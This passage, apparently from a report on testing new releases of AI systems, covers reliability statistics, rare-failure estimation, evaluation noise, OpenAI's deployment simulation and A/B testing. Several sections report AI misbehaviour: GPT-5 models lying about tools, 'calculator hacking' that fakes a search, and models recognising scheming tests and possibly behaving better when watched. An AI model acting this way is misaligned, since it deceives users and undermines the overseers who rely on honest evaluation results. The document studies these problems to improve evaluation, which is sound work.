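Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is unrealistic, since developers know something about how they built the program. But testing adds little support for strong claims even when the observer starts with an opinion. In one of their examples, an observer can conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours only if they already put that chance at about 46% before the test.

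### Each change starts a new count

These results are hard to apply to incremental development because, strictly speaking, a failure-free run is evidence only about the version tested. Littlewood recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software.

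If the online shop replaces its assistant every week, each version handles 140,000 conversations. Even if none of them goes wrong, the team can show only that the version's failure rate is below about 1 in 47,000, and that limit will be no lower after ten years of weekly releases. With daily releases, the limit is about 1 in 6,700.

Repeated attempts can also produce a pass by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 candidates, all with a failure rate exactly at the limit, and gives each a fresh test with a 5% chance of a failure-free run. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team instead fixes the failures and reruns the old tests, the 3/n rule no longer applies, because the candidate has in effect been tailored to those tests.

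To carry evidence over, the team needs an argument that the change was harmless. For ordinary software, an engineer can feed m real inputs to both versions and compare the outputs. If they always match, the two versions differ on fewer than about 3/m of inputs, and the failure rate can have risen by no more than that. This works well for a change to the shop's address check, but not for a new language model, which will word almost every reply differently, so somebody has to judge whether each difference matters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes carrying evidence over as probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because engineers can't explain well enough how the models work.

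### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applies the zero-failure calculation to driverless cars. By its calculation, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

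That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so an injury-free test would need only about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't show, before the public uses the cars, that they are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

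Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. By the same arithmetic, it would cover 275 million miles in about five months. The objection to the number of years is fair, but a company with 100,000 cars in daily use has already released its product. Waymo's driverless taxis have since driven a total of the same order of magnitude as 275 million miles, though with many versions of the software.

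Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones was answering, defended the calculation as a check on overconfidence. It assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, so every mile counts as evidence. If a company can't support its claim even under those conditions, the claim is too strong. Strigini also thought it unrealistic to ignore everything about a car except its mileage, because developers take many precautions before it goes on the road.

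### Giving credit for other evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference combines those precautions with the test record. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. The conservative version requires only beliefs that they can defend, and uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs for everything else.

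For example, before testing, an engineer might be 90% sure that the shop's address check has no fault, without knowing how often it would fail if it had one. After 10,000 clean tests, the most pessimistic assumption is that any fault causes a failure about once in 10,000 tests, because a more frequent fault would probably have shown up and a rarer one would cause fewer failures. On that assumption, the engineer would put the chance of failure on the next test at about 1 in 250,000. An engineer who began with no opinion would put it at about 1 in 10,000.

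The improvement comes from the engineer being 90% sure, before testing, that the software will never fail. The engineer has to justify that figure with design reviews, proofs or the record of similar software. Nobody can be that sure about a language model that picks its words at random, because it gives almost any reply some small probability. Before testing, a team could claim at most that the model's failure rate is probably very low, which is harder to establish.

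*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied the method to driverless cars and extended it to records that contain a few failures. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), accounts for changes to the car or its surroundings by including assessors' beliefs about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), later work uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterwards, assuming that the change was an improvement. Another approach, "confidence bootstrapping", combines the method with staged deployment, so that few people face the risk until safe operation has built up confidence.

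This is the most direct answer to the problem of changing versions, but doubt accumulates with each change. Suppose a team is 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is below some limit, and 95% confident that its latest change didn't raise the rate. Its confidence that the new version meets the same limit could be as low as 90%. After ten such changes, it could be as low as 45%, unless the newer versions have built up records of their own. Strigini concludes that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

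### Making rare failures common enough to count

Researchers have tried to reduce the number of tests language models need by making failures more frequent. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing that checking only one answer per request can miss harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. The most likely answer from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, was harmful for only 1.6% of the requests, but across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

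Their method, importance sampling, tests an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. They made this model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations. Each harmful answer is weighted by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the altered model's. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 times, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A thousand samples from the altered model produce about 100 of these answers, which add up to 0.01 failures per thousand samples, or 1 in 100,000.

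Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method needs access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Each estimate covers one wording of one request, and innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

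Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ask how much a change reduced the rate of a failure, a question that matters more for incremental development. In their main example, they trained the model Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand samples typically contained no failures before or after the training. Finding no failures doesn't establish the failure rate, so comparing the two results can't show whether the training helped.

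They therefore reversed the training's effect on the model's word probabilities and kept going in that direction until failures became common. They measured the failure rate at that point, used the probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how quickly the rate was changing, and extrapolated back to the original models. With about 1,000 labelled samples for each measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts.

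The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing at the same pace all the way back. Its estimates were sometimes wrong, including one about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling did worse when the altered model seldom made the same mistakes as the original. In one case, its estimate was about 1% of the true rate. An auditor couldn't have spotted this error without the direct counts that the method is meant to replace. The evidence also comes from only one model and short pieces of code.

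Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty in *PosteriorBench* when they compared ways of producing rare behaviour on demand. They collected a billion answers from a small model and used the real examples of each behaviour among them as a reference. No method was both efficient and faithful to how the model misbehaves. Special prompts and activation vectors were efficient, but they produced failures that differed from the model's own. Training on real failures worked better with a large enough budget, but it required first finding those failures by ordinary sampling.

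Other methods break one rare event into several more common ones. If 1 in 10 answers is mildly rude, 1 in 10 of those is abusive, and 1 in 10 of those contains a threat, the rate of threats is 1 in 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) works through levels of increasing severity in this way, without access to the model's internals. The method requires a score that rises as answers approach the failure. An all-or-nothing failure, such as paying a refund to the wrong person, has no such score. Searching for failures doesn't solve the problem either, because finding a failure is different from estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

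### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

A team may care less about one question than about the worst of the million that its users will ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller test to estimate the risk from that worst question. They estimate the probability p that the model will give a bad answer to each test question, instead of recording only a pass or fail. Two questions that both pass once may have very different values of p.

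The method converts each question's failure probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. If the upper end of the distribution is regular enough, these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of questions. Suppose the riskiest 1% of questions have failure probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have failure probabilities of at least 1 in 1,000. The forecast minimum is then about 1 in 180 for the riskiest 0.01% and 1 in 49 for the riskiest 0.001%. A product that receives 100,000 questions will, on average, receive one from that last group.

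When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about dangerous substances to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler model fitted to all the questions. The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of questions depend on the line staying straight well beyond the range they checked. Chance can also affect the slope because it is based on only ten questions.

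The forecast also assumes that later users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the questions change, and they note that attackers adapt to the model. A forecast based on the shop's September messages would miss the customs questions that arrive in December. More September messages wouldn't fix that, so developers also need more realistic test inputs, which OpenAI's simulations of deployment are meant to provide.

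## Tests before release, and how well they predict live behaviour

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice as a funnel, in which inexpensive offline estimates eliminate most release candidates and only a few go on to a live experiment. Offline evaluation suits this job because a team can repeat it many times a day without harming anyone. But one candidate may outscore another by chance, and even a real improvement in the offline score may not lead to better results with customers.

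### What each kind of test can miss

A fixed test set is a list of inputs with correct answers or grading rules. The questions stay the same, so a team can compare this week's candidate with last year's. Because of drift, though, an old test set gradually stops resembling the inputs the product receives. Published questions may also have been in a language model's training data, in which case its score partly measures memorisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

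A regression suite collects cases that the product once got wrong and now gets right, such as the relative dates that Nurture Boss's assistant mishandled. It catches old faults that return, but it has no cases for faults nobody has seen yet. This is one way a bad release can pass its checks, as happened with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

In expert hands-on testing, people who know the subject use the candidate version freely. They may notice an odd tone or a subtly wrong explanation that no written test covers, but they see few conversations. If five experts each hold 40 conversations, they have an 87% chance of encountering a fault that affects 1 conversation in 100, but only an 18% chance of encountering one that affects 1 in 1,000.

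Adversarial testers, often called red-teamers, try to make the product fail, so their results don't show how common a failure is in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in response to 15.9% of a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, and in 0.038% of its replies to ordinary users. The first rate is about 400 times the second.

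### Telling a real drop from noise

Suppose the online shop's assistant answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much such scores typically vary:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

Suppose a new version's true accuracy is 77%, 3 points below the old version's, and the team tests it on a different 1,000 questions. Both scores vary, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the team can't distinguish a gap of less than about 3.6 points from chance. It would detect the drop only 37% of the time, and the worse version would get the higher score about one time in 20.

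Much of this noise arises because one set of questions happens to be harder than the other. The team can remove it by giving both versions the same questions. Suppose the old version alone is right on 50 of the 1,000 questions, the new version alone is right on 20, and the two score the same on the rest. The difference is still 3 points, but its standard error is now √(0.07/1,000), or about 0.8 points, so the team would detect the drop about 95% of the time.

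In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic, Miller (2024) recommends this paired comparison wherever practical, since it requires nothing extra. *EngTrace* (2025) gives a formula for planning one. With n questions, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual questions. If the shop's two versions disagree on 7% of questions, s is about 0.26.

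| Test questions | Detectable drop, different questions for each version | Detectable drop, same questions for both |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 4,000 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 16,000 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

Many teams need more precision than their tests provide. The software company Basedash tested whether it could switch to a model that cost 70% less. The cheaper model scored 55.9% and the current one 63.1%, but the company calculated that its test could detect only differences of about 10 points. Most of the changes it ships change the score by 1 to 3 points. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) finds that comparisons between language models and versions compressed to cut running costs are also routinely too small to detect a modest loss in performance.

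Small tests are especially dangerous when a team blocks a release only if the score drops by a statistically significant amount, because a bad candidate passes more easily when the test has fewer questions. It is better to decide beforehand how large a drop is tolerable and require the test to rule out anything worse. If the shop's candidate scores half a point lower on 1,000 paired questions, the 95% confidence interval includes true drops of up to 2.1 points. With 250 questions, it includes drops of up to 3.8 points. A team that can tolerate a 3-point drop should therefore pass the candidate on the larger test but not on the smaller one.

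Even a large test may measure performance poorly for one group of users. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has only about 26 test items per language. At a stricter 1% significance level, it could reliably separate two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items only if their scores in a language differed by at least 34 points. An update could make the shop's assistant much worse in Portuguese without visibly changing its overall score.

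Language models also add noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, a model solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If only overall scores are compared, a difference between two models must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing their results problem by problem reduces that to 8 points, as does averaging several answers to each problem, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, because the team would then be testing something that behaves differently from the product.

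Related questions make a test less precise than it looks. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. If the shop's 1,000 questions are 200 cases worded five ways each, and the assistant always gets all five wordings right or all five wrong, the standard error of its score is 2.8 points instead of 1.3.

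In its February 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own questions, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has wider error bars because it must allow for the choice of questions. A team running a regression suite may care only about those particular cases, but it needs generalized accuracy for most release decisions. NIST also used results from 22 language models to test a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. This gave narrower error bars but required more assumptions. A separate NIST draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid drawing conclusions from a score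 beyond what the test covers, according to Executive Gov.

None of these methods corrects for the bias from trying many candidates on the same questions and keeping the best. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts, any two of which disagree on 7% of 1,000 questions. The highest scorer will, on average, appear about 1.1 points better than it is. A team that ships changes worth 1 to 3 points could easily mistake this for progress, so it needs a second set of questions reserved for the final check.

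### When another model does the grading

People grade slowly, and their standards shift as they go, so many teams use a language model to grade replies. It can score thousands in minutes. Grading more replies reduces random noise but doesn't correct the grader's bias.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, explains when that bias matters most. Suppose a grader approves 95% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. If 80% of the old version's replies are good, the grader will give that version a score of 78%. If 77% of the new version's replies are good and the grader treats them the same way, the new version will score about 75.5%. The team still sees a drop, though it appears as about 2.5 points instead of 3.

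Suppose the new version writes its wrong answers more persuasively, and the grader approves 40% of them. The new version will score 82%, a gain of 4 points, even though the product has become 3 points worse. Adding more test questions only makes the team more confident in this false result. To catch the error, people need to grade a random sample of replies from both versions, without knowing which version wrote each reply, and then compare the grader's error rates on the two versions.

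The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions also affect the score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications. Messing recommends running a small pilot with several graders and wordings before the full test, to see how much the score depends on them.

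### Better scores and better results

The best-known evidence on whether offline gains carry over to live use comes from the travel site Booking.com. In *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, Bernardi and colleagues (2019) concluded from about 150 customer-facing applications that a model's performance is not the same as its business performance. In 23 comparisons of a new model with an existing one, the correlation between offline and business gains was −0.1 (90% confidence interval −0.45 to 0.27). One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare, but became less likely to book.

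Twenty-three comparisons can't rule out a modest link, and measurement noise makes any link look weaker than it is. Schultzberg gives an example where the true offline effects of a company's changes explain 60% of the variation in their true effects on customers. Because the company measures both with error, its records would show only 24%. A team that sees a weak correlation in its records should correct for noise before it abandons the offline test.

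Schultzberg's main point is that a grader can agree perfectly with people and still be a poor guide to which changes to release. The shop needs to know whether a change that raises the offline score also gets more customers' problems solved. It can learn this only from a record of past changes with both offline and A/B test results. With that record, it can immediately ship changes with large offline gains, abandon those with large losses and A/B test the rest.

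The middle group can be very large. Suppose a team accepts a 5% risk of shipping a change that doesn't help and a 5% risk of abandoning one that does. With the figures in Schultzberg's example, the team could ship a change if its offline score rose by at least 3.8 points and abandon it if the score fell by at least 3.9. About nine in ten changes would fall between those limits and still need an A/B test, even though the offline test is a good one. When Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 experiments from an archive kept by the media site Upworthy, all of them still needed an A/B test. Upworthy was testing headlines, so the result may not carry over to AI assistants.

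Teams that skip A/B tests also lose the data that would show when the offline test has stopped predicting live results. Schultzberg recommends running A/B tests on a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip them.

Companies with many past experiments can build a better predictor. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes a live experiment at the German online shop OTTO to find out which offline measures tracked clicks, purchases and units sold. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor built at Meta. Each version of an AI assistant continued the same 4,832 conversations, and a classifier estimated how likely the user was to come back within six hours. A formula then converted the difference between two versions' estimates into a predicted change in live engagement.

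Li and colleagues froze this system and compared its predictions with 113 results from eight later A/B tests. It achieved an F1 of 81.1%, a measure that combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real changes it detected. It never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. Using the classifier's raw score without the conversion gave an F1 of only 34.3% and the wrong direction 31 times. The raw score had reached 75.8% on an earlier set of results, some of which Li and colleagues had used in development, so checking it only on those results would have led to far too much trust in it.

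This is strong evidence that an offline test can predict live results, but the agreement was weaker when the two versions had similar capabilities, as they usually do in incremental development. The system also predicts whether people come back, and they may come back because an answer was wrong. Li and colleagues use it to choose which candidates to A/B test, and still base the release decision on the A/B test.

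### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation tackles the difference between test questions and real ones by using real ones. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
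4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The candidate always replies to a conversation that really happened, so it can't go off course as it can in a shadow run. The drawback is that the test covers only one reply, though OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it tried simulating several.

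Williams and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of delusions, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. The sample excluded business customers, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files.

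The main comparison was with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", the adversarially chosen set on which GPT-5.1 did badly. These prompts cover nine of the categories, and there were three changes from one model to the next, so each method produced 27 predictions about whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

| Actual change in the rate | Predictions | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
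|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation did much better than the prompts on large changes, which matter most. Three of the prompts' six errors on large changes concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose 18-fold, then fell, then rose again. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts were right seven times. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, and nobody knows before a release which changes will be large.

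The simulation also estimates how common each problem will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its median error was a factor of 1.5. The estimate for lying about tools was much closer. The simulation forecast 198 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 with GPT-5.2.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

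The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly less accurate on average by the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). The no-change forecast was hard to beat because many rates had barely moved. In one of its worst forecasts, the simulation predicted that the model would present invented facts as true about half as often as before, but the model did so 20% more often.

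The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast of no change would have been 11 per 100,000, about three times too low.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched those in live use, so any gap had to come from the simulation. Without that gap, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the replays used different software from the live product, and have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it requires another round of forecasts.

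A manager deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered on March 6, 2026, before the release. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, before any of them had seen the live results. The March forecasts were not clearly better than those based on Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts were, but the difference was only narrowly significant after the team corrected an error in the rival forecasts (p = 0.047).

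The search for new misbehaviour has had one success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that a replay would have exposed it before release. That is encouraging, but they ran the replay after release, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. If the shop replays a refund request, the candidate needs a believable response from the payment system without touching the real one. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then judged which sessions were real. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitator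 ran without these resources. Random guessing would give 50%. The imitator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still detect the difference.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It undermines safety tests in particular, because a good result may not hold once customers are using the model.

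Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12% of simulated ones and 98.9–100% of those from each group of conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in it, so Williams and colleagues also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. This reasoning mentioned that the model's conduct was being tested in 26.8% of tests for scheming (covert pursuit of its own aims), but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Broader reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded appeared in 62% of the scheming tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning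 was also more likely to affect the model's behaviour in the scheming tests.

Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that the model is being tested, though Williams and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its style. Their counts also depend on the model writing that it may be in a test, which future models may not do.

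### Public conversations, rare failures and new features

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more.

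*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and few resemble long tasks with tools. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would have to, made less difference, raising the average error for misconduct from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

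Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri's designers were looking for rare and serious misconduct, and WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common, milder faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Replaying public chats would be useful for judging serious risks only if the first one is.

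Even private data contain too few rare failures to measure how often they happen. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If a million replays show no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330,000 by the 3/n rule. Replays could miss even the shop's more common address leak, at 1 in 50,000. Ten days of conversations should include about four cases, but the recordings may lack the message that would have fooled the new version, because an impostor whom the old version turned away may have left before sending it.

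Old conversations also become less representative as people change how they use a product. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations available. This would help the shop test how a candidate handles December's customs questions once the first of them had arrived, but not how the first candidate able to change an order's delivery address would use that ability, because neither customers nor thieves have yet asked the assistant to do that.

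## A/B tests on live users

An A/B test gives the new version to some customers, so it can show how they respond to it. Replaying old conversations can't show this, because the customers in them never used the new version. Large companies rely heavily on A/B tests. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 a year.

### Why the assignment must be random

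Suppose the online shop lets customers choose between its old and new assistants, and those who choose the new one buy more. The new assistant may not be the reason, because people who try new features are probably keener on the shop already. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023), an encyclopedia entry, introduces the problem with a company that looks at how many users of a new feature cancel their subscriptions. Random assignment solves the problem by giving both groups nearly the same mix of keen and lukewarm customers, and it also balances differences that nobody recorded. Any gap between the groups then comes from the new version or from chance, and the team can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce.

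The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that someone who writes twice gets the same version both times. It should also count results by customer, because two conversations with the same person are not independent evidence.

Software bugs can distort how users are assigned to versions. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues describe a test in which the foundation behind Wikipedia rounded the corners of its donation box and got an estimated effect of −15%, which its staff found implausible. The new version should have had half the data throughout, but a bug made its share vary between 50% and 100%. If more of its visitors came in weeks when donations were low, it would look worse for that reason alone. Testing platforms therefore compare each group's size with the planned size and flag the whole experiment as unreliable if they don't match.

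### Better, or not much worse

Before the test, the team picks a primary metric, the measure the new version should improve. The shop could use the share of customers who don't have to write again within a week. The team also picks guardrail metrics, such as customer satisfaction and the number of refunds paid in error.

To show that the new version is better, the team needs a 95% confidence interval for the change that lies entirely above zero (a superiority test). For a guardrail, the team can set a margin of tolerable loss beforehand, as with offline scores, and require the interval to exclude any larger loss (a non-inferiority test). If the shop will tolerate a one-point drop in satisfaction, an interval from −0.7 to +0.3 points passes, even though the new version may be slightly worse.

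A test that finds no significant drop doesn't show that a change is harmless, though teams often read it that way. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In their test of the final version, the amount of suggested code that users kept for at least five minutes changed by −2.4%, with an interval from −8.4% to +3.6%. The drop wasn't significant, but the test couldn't rule out a loss of 8%, so the version would have failed if it had been required to rule out a loss of more than 5%. Microsoft released it after also considering other metrics and hands-on testing.

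When a test has several metrics, the team needs a rule that states beforehand which results lead to release. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule. A change should improve at least one success metric and pass the non-inferiority test on every guardrail. No metric may get significantly worse, and the experiment must pass checks such as the one on group sizes. For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as a guardrail, in case the extra music listening replaces it.

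Success metrics and guardrails affect the error rates differently. A useless change tested on five independent success metrics at the 5% level will pass at least one test 23% of the time, so Spotify makes each success test stricter. Guardrails need no such correction, because a change that damages a guardrail metric can get through only if that metric's test misses the damage. But each added guardrail is another chance to block a good change. With one success metric and four guardrails, a good change that has an independent 80% chance of passing each test will pass all five only 33% of the time. Guaranteeing an 80% chance overall requires a 96% chance on each test, which takes about 75% more users.

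### How many users a test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. Teams usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. If each group has n users and the metric has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between the groups is σ√(2/n). An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect, δ, must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) gives n = 15.7σ²/δ², which Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, round up to

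n = 16σ²/δ²

Suppose 5% of the shop's customers make a purchase, and the team wants to detect a relative change of 5%, from 5% to 5.25%. The variance σ² for an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 here. The absolute change δ is 0.0025. The test needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025², or about 122,000 users in each group.

Suppose the new version raises a harm from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 users. The variance differs between the groups, so the team uses the average, about 0.00015. The difference to detect, δ, is 0.0001, so the test needs 16 × 0.00015 / 0.0001², or about 240,000 users in each group.

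If each of the shop's 20,000 daily conversations is with a different customer, each group gains 10,000 users a day:

| Change to detect | Users in each group | Time at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases rise from 5% to 5.25% | 122,000 | 12 days |
| Purchases rise from 5% to 5.05% | 3.04 million | 10 months |
| Harm doubles from 10 per 100,000 | 240,000 | 24 days |
| Harm doubles from 2 per 100,000 | 1.2 million | 4 months |

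The last row matches the shop's address leak, at one in 50,000. However rare the harm, the team should expect about 24 people to suffer it under the old version and 48 under the new one before the test can reliably detect a doubling. That may be acceptable for wrong delivery dates, but the shop should not learn about leaked addresses this way.

Small improvements also take many users to detect, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues say that gains are typically below 1% and rarely above 2–3%. Products that use language models can do better. In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), a model that reordered property listings raised clicks by 5.3%. But *PageLLM* (2025) reports a test of a similar idea on more than 10 million users of a shopping site, and the significant gains ranged from 0.14% to 1.01%.

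The same formula gives the sample size for a non-inferiority test, with the margin in place of δ, if the two versions are in fact equally good. Showing that purchases have not fallen by more than 1% therefore takes about 3 million users in each group. If the shop releases a new version every week, each group gets only 70,000 users, too few for any test in the table.

### Stopping early, trying often and trusting the winner

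Results arrive daily, so a team may be tempted to stop the test as soon as the new version is significantly ahead. This makes false positives more likely, because random variation could produce a significant result at any check. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024), checking three times raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%.

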